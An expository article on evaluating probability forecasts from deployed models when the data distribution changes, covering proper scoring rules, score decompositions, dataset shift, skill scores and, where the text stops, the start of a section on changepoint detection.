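# Scoring a forecasting or classifying model when its data distribution changes: proper scoring rules and changepoint detection

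## Probability forecasts, proper scores and changing data

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. Weather services issue such forecasts for rain, hospitals issue them for deaths in intensive care, and many machine-learning classifiers produce one for every case they process. A proper scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast based on the outcome, and the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Changepoint detection, a separate area of statistics, is used to find the times at which the distribution of a series changes. Both matter when a model stays in service for months or years, because the data distribution can change in that time and somebody has to decide which scores to average together.

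In meteorology, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster who knows the grading scale may end up "playing the system", and proposed a squared-error penalty under which forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic penalty in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy was the first to state the general property of such penalties clearly, in 1956. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, then proposed judging a forecasting system by its sequential record, with each forecast made before its outcome. He called this approach "prequential", short for "predictive sequential", as he explains in his tutorial *Prequential Analysis*. Since no observation contributes to its own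 forecast, the approach avoids the overly optimistic results that come from testing a model on data it has already fitted. Proper scores are now used in training as well as evaluation, as in *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on language-model agents that forecast events.

### A model and its record

Suppose that at six every morning a hospital's classifier gives the probability that the 20-bed intensive care unit will fill up before midnight. A monitoring record is the time-ordered list of a deployed model's inputs, forecasts and outcomes. The table below shows six days of an invented record for this classifier. Its last two columns hold penalties that the next few paragraphs define.

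| Day | Beds in use at 6 a.m. | Forecast | Unit filled? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.10 | no | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.40 | yes | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.70 | yes | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.20 | no | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.70 | no | 0.490 | 1.204 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.05 | no | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| Mean | | | | 0.165 | 0.476 |

The true probability on each morning would be the most useful column, but it cannot be logged. Without it, one row can't show whether a forecast was bad. The unit stayed below capacity on day 5, but if the true probability of reaching capacity was 0.70, that would happen on three such mornings in ten. The model therefore has to be judged on many rows together.

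### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule is a function S(p, y) that assigns a penalty to the forecast p once the outcome y has arrived. Write S(p, q) for the expected penalty when the outcome really follows the probability q. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel use, the rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and every q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who believes q has exactly one best announcement, which is q.

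The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − y)², with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Brier's original version sums over both classes and so comes out twice as large.) The proof that it is strictly proper takes three lines. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)², and it fails to happen with probability 1 − q and costs p². The expected penalty is therefore

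q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

In their simplest form, the entropy term is q(1 − q), which the forecaster cannot change, and the divergence term is (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Many of the problems with scoring when the data distribution changes come from confusing the two.

Some common scores are not strictly proper. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the absolute error |p − y| as an example of an improper rule. If the event has probability q, the expected error is q + p(1 − 2q). This is linear in p, so a forecast of 0 or 1 always minimizes it. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best to forecast 1. The misclassification rate is proper but not strictly proper. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, it depends only on which side of one half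 the forecast falls. If a model's forecasts under the same conditions drifted from 0.55 to 0.99, its misclassification rate would not show the change.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, so it is −ln p if the event occurs and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. If the event has probability q, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the only minimum is again at p = q.

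The Brier score and the log score diverge for probabilities near 0 and 1, because the Brier score can never exceed 1 while the log score has no upper limit. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare real day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a forecast from Trinity College Dublin. The Dublin forecast's mean log score was 0.587, but the Korean forecast's was infinite, which can result from a single day when something happened that the forecast had given zero probability. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, the economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes wrongly assigning zero probability to something very unlikely "an unforgivable sin". In a monitoring record, one such forecast makes the average infinite for every window that contains it,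 and for the whole record from then on.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. All proper scores rank the true probabilities first, but they weight errors differently, so the operator has to choose a score based on how the forecasts will be used. The sign convention also varies in the literature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a higher score as better, whereas most of the recent work treats the score as a penalty. From here on, lower scores are better.

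### Forecasts of a number

The same hospital might want a forecast of how many patients will arrive tomorrow. The forecast is then a whole distribution, which one can write as a distribution function F, where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than z. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each threshold z, the integrand is just the Brier score of the yes-or-no forecast "at most z", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. If the forecast puts all its probability on a single number, the CRPS reduces to the distance between that number and the outcome.

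*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) notes that the CRPS favours distributions with probability close to the outcome, and that the log score lacks this feature. Suppose 12 patients arrive at a hospital. One forecast gave probability 0.1 to 12 and 0.9 to 13, and another gave 0.1 to 12 and 0.9 to 30. Both get a log score of 2.30, because both gave the same probability to what happened. Their CRPS values are 0.81 and 14.58 patients. The CRPS is the better score here, because being out by one patient is plainly better for a hospital than being out by eighteen.

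The probability integral transform (PIT) is another tool for numerical forecasts. It is the forecast distribution function evaluated at the outcome, F(y), so an outcome at the forecast's 90th percentile has a PIT value of 0.9. For continuous distributions, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when every forecast equals the true distribution, so a lopsided histogram is evidence that some forecasts are wrong.

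A flat histogram is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are good. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew a state μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. They compared four forecasters. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but mixes the correct distribution with one shifted up or down by 1. The fourth, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each round at random to one of three students: one forecasts half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with too much spread. All four forecasters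 produced essentially flat histograms.

Proper scores separate forecasters that the PIT cannot. In this set-up, the expected log score is 1.42 for the ideal forecaster and 1.77 for the climatological one. A PIT histogram also ignores the order of the forecasts, so pooling forecasts can hide errors within each period. If the three students in Hamill's example had worked in three equal blocks, one after another, the histogram over the whole period would have looked just as flat, although the forecasts in every block were biased or too wide.

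### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Among the mornings when the hospital's model issues 0.70, the unit should fill on 70 percent. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no event means how close they come to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", and proper scores take both into account.

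Brier's paper describes a series of 85 rain forecasts in which rain followed in no more than half of the cases given a probability of at least 0.80. The forecasts were informative but overconfident, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. The paper also gives a record of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have been perfectly calibrated on that record but would not have distinguished rainy days from dry ones. It would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, or 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, scored 0.19, or about 0.095 here.

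### What can change

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used different names for the same type of change in data and the same name for different types. They classified the changes by which part of the joint distribution of the input x and the outcome y changes.

The distribution of inputs may change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call covariate shift. For example, winter may bring more mornings with 18 beds in use, but the unit fills on such mornings as often as it did in summer. A model that was exactly right at every input stays exactly right, although a larger share of its cases may now be hard to predict.

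In prior probability shift, the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. During a pandemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but those who have it show the same symptoms as before. The shift changes the correct probability for a given input, so forecasts learned before it become inaccurate. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, a single measurement centres on 2 in one class and on −2 in the other, with equal spread, and the share of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For a case that measures 0, halfway between the two centres, the correct probability of the first class also rises from 0.5 to 0.7. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises at every other value too, though only slightly at the extremes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists the probability of the outcome given the input among the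 things that a prior shift alters.

The relation between input and outcome may also change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example. Before 2020, doctors would have labelled certain patchy shadows on a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia, but afterwards the correct label for the same image might be COVID-19 pneumonia.

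Whether a change in outcome frequency counts as model failure depends on what the model is for. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that accuracy changes with the share of each class, so an alarm on error rates can go off even when the classifier separates the classes as well as before. That objection is fair when the classifier only assigns cases to classes. If people act on the predicted probabilities, a prior shift that the model has missed is a fault, though often an easy one to repair.

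Deployed models seldom face only one kind of change, and Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that the categories overlap. They add that a change in the inputs can be detected without labels, while detecting a change in the relation between input and outcome typically requires them. Clinical records give some idea of how these changes mix.

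- The EuroSCORE model for cardiac surgery went out of date because patients' outcomes improved quickly, as *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recounts.
- *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a Polish registry from 2010 to 2020, found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between eras. Yet the fitted model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before; it mainly predicted too many deaths in the last fifth of the period, an error that re-estimating the baseline risk can correct.
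- In *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, missing inputs and late data went along with worsening calibration more consistently than changes in the patients did.

The last of these is a useful corrective, because a blank field in the data feed can worsen a model's predictions even when the people it describes haven't changed.

Changes also differ in timing. A regime is a stretch of time in which the data distribution is roughly constant, and a changepoint is a time at which the distribution of a monitored series changes. An abrupt change moves from one regime to the next at a single point. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives the example of a fraud pattern that changes overnight. A gradual change takes longer, as when users' preferences shift over some weeks. Cerqueira and colleagues describe such a change by a start, an end and a width, with old and new patterns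 mixed in between, so any single date assigned to it is partly a convention. In a recurring change, an old regime comes back. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) mentions the jump in fraud around Black Friday each year. In that case, the most relevant scores for this November may be twelve months old, and a rule that keeps only recent data would discard them.

### One average or many

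A proper score remains proper when the data distribution changes. Each day, forecasting that day's true probability minimizes the expected penalty, even if the probability has changed since the day before. The expected total over any list of days fixed in advance is therefore lowest for a forecaster who gives the true probability every day. However, after a change, the average score describes the model's current performance less well.

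A cruder model issues a forecast of 0.2 every morning for a year. For the first 300 days the event happens with probability 0.2, and the expected Brier score is 0.16. The probability then jumps to 0.6 for the remaining 65 days, and the expected score rises to 0.40. The expected average for the year is 0.203, which doesn't match the model's performance in either regime. An operator who sees only that average at the end of December will badly underestimate how poor the forecasts have become. Prati and de Faria write that weighting all past cases equally "assumes an unchanging world".

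The obvious answer is to average scores over a short, recent window, meaning a set of consecutive times. Prati and de Faria also describe a smoother version in which the weight of old cases fades exponentially. Both methods reduce the effective number of observations, and single scores are very noisy. The crude model's daily Brier score can only be 0.04 or 0.64. If the true probability is still 0.2 and days are independent, about one week in seven contains three or more events and so averages 0.297 or higher. After the jump to 0.6, about one week in ten contains two events or fewer and averages 0.211 or lower, which would look like a slightly unlucky week under the old regime. A 30-day window cuts the standard deviation of the average in the old regime from about 0.09 to 0.04, but takes up to a month to clear out stale days.

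Short windows are even less informative when events are rare. If an event has a probability of 0.02 each day, more than half of all 30-day windows contain no event, and the average score over such a window gives no direct evidence of how the model performs on event days, which matter most. Lengthening the window helps only if the added days come from the same regime, and the operator has to infer where regimes change, often from the same noisy scores.

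## What log and Brier scores do when the distribution changes

A rising Brier score can mean that the model has gone wrong or that the event has become harder to predict, because its expected value is the entropy term q(1 − q) plus the divergence term (p − q)². The log score has the same structure. Take its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), then add and subtract the score that a perfect forecaster would receive:

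S(p, q) = [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The entropy term, in the left-hand brackets, is the Shannon entropy of the event. It is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at ln 2, about 0.693, when q is one half. The divergence term, in the right-hand brackets, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same split for any proper score. The entropy is S(q, q), the divergence is S(p, q) − S(q, q), and propriety means that the divergence is never negative.

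### One forecast, three event rates

Suppose a model correctly forecasts a 10 percent chance of some daily event. The true rate then rises to 40 percent, and the model's forecast either moves to 40 percent or stays at 10. In another case, the rate falls from 10 to 2 percent and the forecast stays at 10. The table gives each expected score as the sum of entropy and divergence.

| True rate | Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
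|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 + 0 = 0.090 | 0.325 + 0 = 0.325 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 + 0 = 0.240 | 0.673 + 0 = 0.673 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.240 + 0.090 = 0.330 | 0.673 + 0.311 = 0.984 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.020 + 0.006 = 0.026 | 0.098 + 0.051 = 0.149 |

The model that follows the rate up to 40 percent is perfect before and after the change, yet its log score doubles and its Brier score rises by an even larger factor. Retraining could not lower either score. When the model stays at 10 percent, its Brier score rises by 0.24, but only 0.09 of that comes from the forecast being wrong. The fall to 2 percent is worse for an operator, because the model now overstates the risk fivefold but has the best scores in the table.

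This happens because, for a fixed forecast p, the expected Brier score is p² + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in the event rate q. With p = 0.10 the line is 0.01 + 0.8q, so the score improves as the event gets rarer, reaching 0.01 when the event stops happening. The line touches the hump-shaped entropy curve q(1 − q) at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between them is the divergence term. The expected log score of the same forecast is also a straight line, 0.105 + 2.197q. So if a model always issues the same forecast, a chart of either score over successive windows shows only the event rate, on a different scale.

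*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025), a commentary on clinical prediction models, compares the effect of a change in the true rate with the effect of a forecast error. If the true rate rises from q to q + ε and the forecast matches it exactly, the expected Brier score changes by ε(1 − 2q − ε). If the rate stays at q and the forecast is off by ε, the expected score rises by ε². A change in the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises a perfect forecaster's expected score by 0.07, while a forecast error of 0.1 adds 0.01.

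Hoessly also simulated outcomes from models of osteoporosis and smoking fitted to American health survey data, treating the fitted risks as the truth. Osteoporosis forecasts that were all 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064. Perfect smoking forecasts had a worse score, 0.168, because smoking is more common and less predictable than osteoporosis.

Matching event rates do not guarantee that scores are comparable, as another of Hoessly's simulations shows. The event happened half the time in both of its populations. In the first, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a Brier score of 0.179. In the second, the true probabilities clustered around one half, and perfect forecasts scored 0.200, a worse score. Two windows of a monitoring record can differ in the same way even when their event counts match.

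Random variation in the score can also hide a forecasting error. In 95 percent of simulations with 300 cases each, perfect smoking forecasts scored between 0.145 and 0.191. Adding 0.1 to every forecast raised the median score only from 0.168 to 0.178, well inside that range.

### What an average score estimates

*Evaluating probability forecasts* shows, without assuming stationarity, that the average score still estimates a definite quantity when the data distribution drifts. This differs from the textbook treatment, in which an average estimates a fixed expected value and the distribution must stay the same.

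Let pᵢ be the forecast for case i, issued before the outcome yᵢ, and let qᵢ be the true probability given everything that has happened so far. Define the surprise in case i as

dᵢ = S(pᵢ, yᵢ) − S(pᵢ, qᵢ),

the actual score minus its expected value at that moment. Because yᵢ can only be 0 or 1, the surprise equals a(pᵢ)(yᵢ − qᵢ), where a(p) is the penalty if the event happens minus the penalty if it doesn't. For the Brier score a(p) = 1 − 2p, and for the log score a(p) = ln((1 − p)/p). Given the past, yᵢ − qᵢ averages to zero, so the running total of the surprises behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. As long as the variances of the surprises stay bounded on average, the law of large numbers for martingales makes their mean shrink to zero with probability 1.

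The average score over a list of times fixed in advance therefore estimates the mean of the conditional expected scores at those times, even if the probabilities qᵢ jump, drift or depend on earlier outcomes. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2023) even let an adversary choose each day's probability after seeing the forecasts. They estimate the mean conditional expected difference between two forecasters' scores and track it over time with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often one checks them.

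The weakness is in the target, which describes only the days that were scored. For the crude model that issued 0.2 all year, the target is the misleading yearly average of 0.203. More data of the same kind would only estimate that average more precisely, and the theorem doesn't imply that next month's expected score will be close to it.

The same algebra gives a margin of error, because the variance of one surprise is a(pᵢ)²qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). The true probabilities qᵢ are unknown, but q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, and for the Brier score a(p) lies between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of an average over n cases is therefore at most 1/(2√n), or 0.05 for 100 cases. The log score has no such bound, because a(p) grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0. At a forecast of 0.001, it is already 6.9.

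An operator would usually prefer to know the divergence term alone, since it measures the model's error, but one outcome per case is not enough to isolate it. *Evaluating probability forecasts* estimates it by assuming "risk buckets", groups of cases that share one true probability q. The spread of outcomes within a bucket gives an estimate of q(1 − q), and subtracting this from the Brier score leaves an estimate of the mean squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The assumption is plausible for loans with the same credit grade in the same year, but it fails if a bucket contains cases from both before and after a changepoint. If half the cases in a bucket have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.6, the outcomes vary as if the probability were 0.4 throughout. The method would then subtract 0.24 instead of the true average of 0.20, and so understate the model's error.

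What counts as the "true probability" also depends on the evidence available. *AlphaBet* divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is between the best forecast from all the available evidence and the best forecast from the evidence the system gathered. The reporting gap is between that second forecast and the number the system issued. Suppose half of a hospital's mornings are quiet, with a 0.1 chance that the intensive care unit fills up, and half are busy, with a 0.5 chance. A model that uses the bed count to forecast these probabilities correctly has an expected Brier score of 0.17. If the bed-count feed goes blank, the best remaining forecast is 0.3 every day, which has an expected score of 0.21, so the information gap is 0.04. If the model issues 0.2 instead of 0.3, it adds a reporting gap of 0.01.

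The whole 0.05 is divergence relative to everything the hospital knows, but 0.04 of it is entropy relative to the information that reached the model. Both counts are correct. Anyone who tells an operator that a rise in the score is "just entropy" should say which information they mean, because the hospital can usually fix a broken data feed.

### Rare events under the two rules

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.001 and the event has become twenty times as common, with a true rate of 0.02, the expected Brier score is 0.01996. A perfect forecaster would get 0.0196, so the model's error makes up less than 2 percent of the score. The expected log score is 0.139, and the error (the divergence) makes up 0.041 of it, or about 30 percent.

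*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds that, for an event with a true probability of 0.001, the Brier score is sensitive to absolute differences between forecasts and the log score to relative ones. Forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0019 are both off by 0.0009, so they have the same Brier divergence. But the lower forecast, which understates the risk tenfold, has more than five times the log divergence of the higher one. The paper suggests that the log score may suit alarm systems, where an overconfident forecast can put lives at risk.

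Hoessly discusses a starker case, in which an event has a true probability of 0.1 and one model forecasts 0 while another forecasts 0.25. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out scores better. Its expected penalty under the log score is infinite, while the other model's is about 0.40. Most people would prefer the log score's ranking here, but someone whose loss is proportional to the squared error would have no reason to.

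If the forecast never varies, the average log and Brier scores both depend on the data only through the number of events, so a test built on one will agree with the same test built on the other. The scores behave differently when a record mixes easy and hard cases. An event given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total log score, ten times the penalty for a forecast of 0.5. Under the Brier score it adds 0.998, four times the penalty for a forecast of 0.5. The average log score therefore responds more to a few unforeseen events and less to everyday errors. This makes it good for detecting when events given very low probabilities have started to happen, but bad for measuring gradual loss of accuracy in forecasts near the middle of the probability range.

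### Capping the penalty and clipping the forecast

A single forecast of zero can make the average log score infinite, so most software limits the score. Two ways of doing this look nearly identical in code, but only one is safe.

Capping the log score puts a floor under the probability given to the outcome that happened. With a floor of 0.001, no penalty can exceed 6.91. *AlphaBet* proves that this capped score is improper. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.0005, a forecaster who says 0.0005 has an expected penalty of 0.00345 from the days when the event happens, where the cap applies, plus 0.00050 from the other days. A forecaster who says 0 has the same expected penalty from event days and none from the others, so the false forecast has the lower expected penalty.

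The cap also distorts forecasts of probabilities just above the floor, in the low range for which people choose the log score. A forecast of zero has a better expected score than an honest forecast whenever the true probability is below about 0.0027, roughly e times the floor. If a risk tripled from 0.0008 to 0.0024, the forecast with the best expected score under the cap would still be zero.

Clipping moves the forecast itself into an allowed range, say 0.001 to 0.999, before scoring. A forecast of 0 becomes 0.001, so it also receives a small penalty on days without the event, which removes the advantage of forecasting 0. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that the best allowed forecast is the true probability, or the nearest end of the range if the true probability lies outside it. Honest forecasts therefore remain optimal, and the rule is still proper. It is no longer strictly proper,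 because forecasts of 0, 0.0005 and 0.0009 all become 0.001 and receive the same score.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) clips probabilities at one in a million, which limits the log penalty to 13.8. In a 100-day window, a single event to which the model assigned zero probability then raises the average by 0.138, compared with 0.069 if the limit is 0.001. Two dashboards showing the same model on the same days can therefore differ by 0.069 because they use different limits, and changing the limit halfway through the record would look like a change in the data.

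*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives a principled way to choose the clipping limit. If people act whenever a forecast exceeds some threshold, their regret is the extra loss from acting on the forecast instead of on the outcome itself. The score of forecasts clipped to the range from a to b equals this regret averaged over all thresholds in that range, up to a constant factor and a term that does not depend on the forecasts. The average weights thresholds evenly for the Brier score, and evenly on the log-odds scale for the log score. So if nobody at the hospital would act differently on a risk of one in a thousand than on one in a million, clipping at 0.001 discards only distinctions that don't affect decisions.

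### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The entropy and divergence terms refer to true probabilities that nobody can observe. A related decomposition replaces them with quantities that one can estimate from a record. For each forecast value p, let r(p) be the frequency of the event among the cases with that forecast, and let r̄ be the frequency over the whole record. The expected Brier score equals

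r̄(1 − r̄) − average of (r(p) − r̄)² + average of (p − r(p))².

The three parts are called uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always issues the overall event rate. Resolution is the improvement in score from sorting cases into groups with different event rates; Waghmare and Ziegel call it discrimination ability. Miscalibration is the penalty for giving those groups probabilities that differ from their event rates. Murphy derived this decomposition for squared error in 1973, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) treats it as a special case of a more general decomposition. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) explains that for other proper scores, the score's own entropy and divergence replace the squared terms.

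*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) states that resolution is zero only if the forecast gives no information about the chance of the event, and that miscalibration is zero only if every forecast equals the event rate among the cases that received it. Recalibrating the forecasts on the record itself gives estimates of both. The improvement in the mean score is the miscalibration, and the recalibrated forecasts' advantage over the constant forecast r̄ is the resolution.

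The hospital example shows how different kinds of change affect the parts of the score. At the start, half of all mornings are busy, and the model correctly forecasts a probability of 0.1 on quiet mornings and 0.5 on busy ones.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Three quarters of mornings are busy | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.21 |
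| Overall event rate rises to 0.5, same mix of mornings within each class | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| True probability becomes 0.3 on every morning | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Bed-count feed fails, model issues 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |

The busier season is a covariate shift that changes uncertainty and resolution but leaves this model calibrated, because the model is exactly right for each type of morning. A model that is calibrated only on average, with errors that cancel between types, can lose its calibration when the mix of types changes.

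The rise in the overall event rate is a prior probability shift. The true probabilities rise to about 0.21 and 0.70, so all three parts of the score change. Resolution improves because the two types of morning now differ more. In a concept shift where the probability becomes 0.3 regardless of the bed count, the inputs and the overall event rate look normal, and the score worsens only through resolution and miscalibration.

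The busy season and the dead feed both produce a Brier score of 0.21, so the score alone can't show whether to add beds or send a technician.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* further splits miscalibration into an unconditional part, which arises when forecasts are too high or too low on average, and a conditional part, which covers everything else. Shifting all the forecasts can remove an average bias but cannot fix a model that is too low on busy mornings and too high on quiet ones.

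A model's Brier score can improve even when one of its components gets worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It compared questions that resolved by the end of 2024, before the Claude models' training data ended, with questions that resolved after mid-2025. Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193, but its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034, so it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration fell from 0.023 to 0.012, and uncertainty fell from 0.233 to 0.215, which is more than the total improvement in the score. The confidence intervals for resolution in the two periods overlap slightly, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the better score is little evidence that the model had better foresight on new events.

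Short windows distort these estimates. Suppose a 30-day window has three groups of ten forecasts, and every forecast gives the correct probability, which is around 0.3. By chance, the observed frequency in each group will differ from the true probability, with a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/10 = 0.021. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its estimated miscalibration will average about 0.02, close to the 0.03 that the prior shift caused in the table.

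Long windows can have the opposite problem and understate miscalibration. Suppose a model forecasts 0.3 throughout two regimes of equal length, with event rates of 0.1 and 0.5. The event frequency over the whole record is 0.3, so the pooled miscalibration is zero, although it is 0.04 within each regime. The pooled calculation counts this error as uncertainty, as if it were unavoidable.

### Skill scores and the pooled base rate

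Forecasters often try to adjust for how hard an event is to predict by dividing the model's score by that of a reference forecast. The Brier skill score is 1 − B/B₀, where B is the model's mean Brier score and B₀ is that of the reference, usually a constant forecast of the event's overall frequency. A skill of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than the reference. Because B₀ changes with the event rate, skill seems well suited to data whose distribution drifts.

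If two regimes of equal length have event rates of 10 and 50 percent, and a model forecasts 0.1 throughout the first and 0.5 throughout the second, its mean Brier score is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. A reference that always forecasts the pooled event rate of 0.3 scores 0.21, so the model's pooled skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21 = 0.19. Within each regime, the model's skill is 0 because its forecasts are identical to those of a reference that uses the regime's own event rate. The log score also gives zero skill within each regime, and a pooled skill of 0.17.

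Meteorologists encounter this problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than draw at random from the local climate. One island's daily maximum temperature varies around α and the other's around −α, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the event is a temperature above zero. They simulated 40,000 days of forecasts and found that the pooled skill grew as α increased, although the true skill was always zero. With α = 1, the event rates are 84 and 16 percent, and the Brier formula gives a pooled skill of about 0.46.

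The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras computed the equitable threat score, a skill measure for yes-or-no forecasts, for rain above 5 millimetres in 25 winters of United States rainfall forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they scored six climate categories separately and averaged the results.

Recognizing the regime is sometimes a skill. If a model detects from its inputs that a new disease has arrived and raises its forecasts before anybody else notices, it deserves credit, but comparing it with the rate inside the new regime gives it none. It deserves no such credit for recognizing winter, which everyone already knows about. The pooled figure cannot distinguish these cases, so the sensible reference is whatever the operator could have forecast without the model. A pooled rate computed at the end of the year is not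 such a forecast, and strictly speaking neither is a regime's own rate, since nobody knows it on the regime's first day.

Hamill and Juras propose two repairs. The first keeps a single ratio but scores the reference separately in each regime before adding up. This removes the false skill in the two-regime example, but it gives more weight to regimes where the event is more uncertain. In the example, the 50 percent regime gets a weight of 0.25/0.34, or 74 percent. The second repair computes a skill score inside each regime and averages the scores, weighted by regime length. If a model has a skill of 0.4 in the 10 percent regime and 0 in the 50 percent regime, the single ratio gives 0.11 and the average gives 0.20. The average is easier to interpret, but Hamill and Juras warn that it may be sensitive to outliers when samples are small. A regime with little uncertainty has a tiny reference score,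 and dividing by it can make the skill very negative after one bad day.

Small samples also make the reference look better than it is. Estimating the event rate from the same n cases being scored makes the expected reference score 1 − 1/n times what it should be. In a regime of ten cases, a model that issues exactly the right constant probability appears about 11 percent worse than the reference. Hamill and Juras advise taking the rate from independent data where possible, and checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero before trusting any other result.

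Other references track difficulty case by case. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses prediction-market prices, because the outcome of the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly certain some hours before it resolves. ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting systems, subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from its Brier score (*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 2026). The adjusted score is still proper because the forecast cannot affect the amount subtracted. When two models are scored on the same cases, the entropy term cancels from the paired difference, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

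A hospital with one model and no betting market has to use event rates as its baseline, with a separate rate for each regime. Li and colleagues compared each model with the event rate of the period being scored. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a modest advantage over the constant forecast's score of about 0.216. Li and colleagues used training cutoffs to choose the date that divided their questions. Most operators have no such date and must estimate the date of the change from their data.

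## Cutting the record into segments with changepoint detection

If nobody knows when the data changed, an operator can estimate the date with retrospective changepoint detection. The algorithm looks for a date where describing the data before and after it separately fits much better than using one description for the whole record. Because the record already exists, the algorithm can use data from June to judge whether something changed in May. Online detectors raise alarms as the data arrive, so they have to work without later data.

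### Segmentation as a penalized cost

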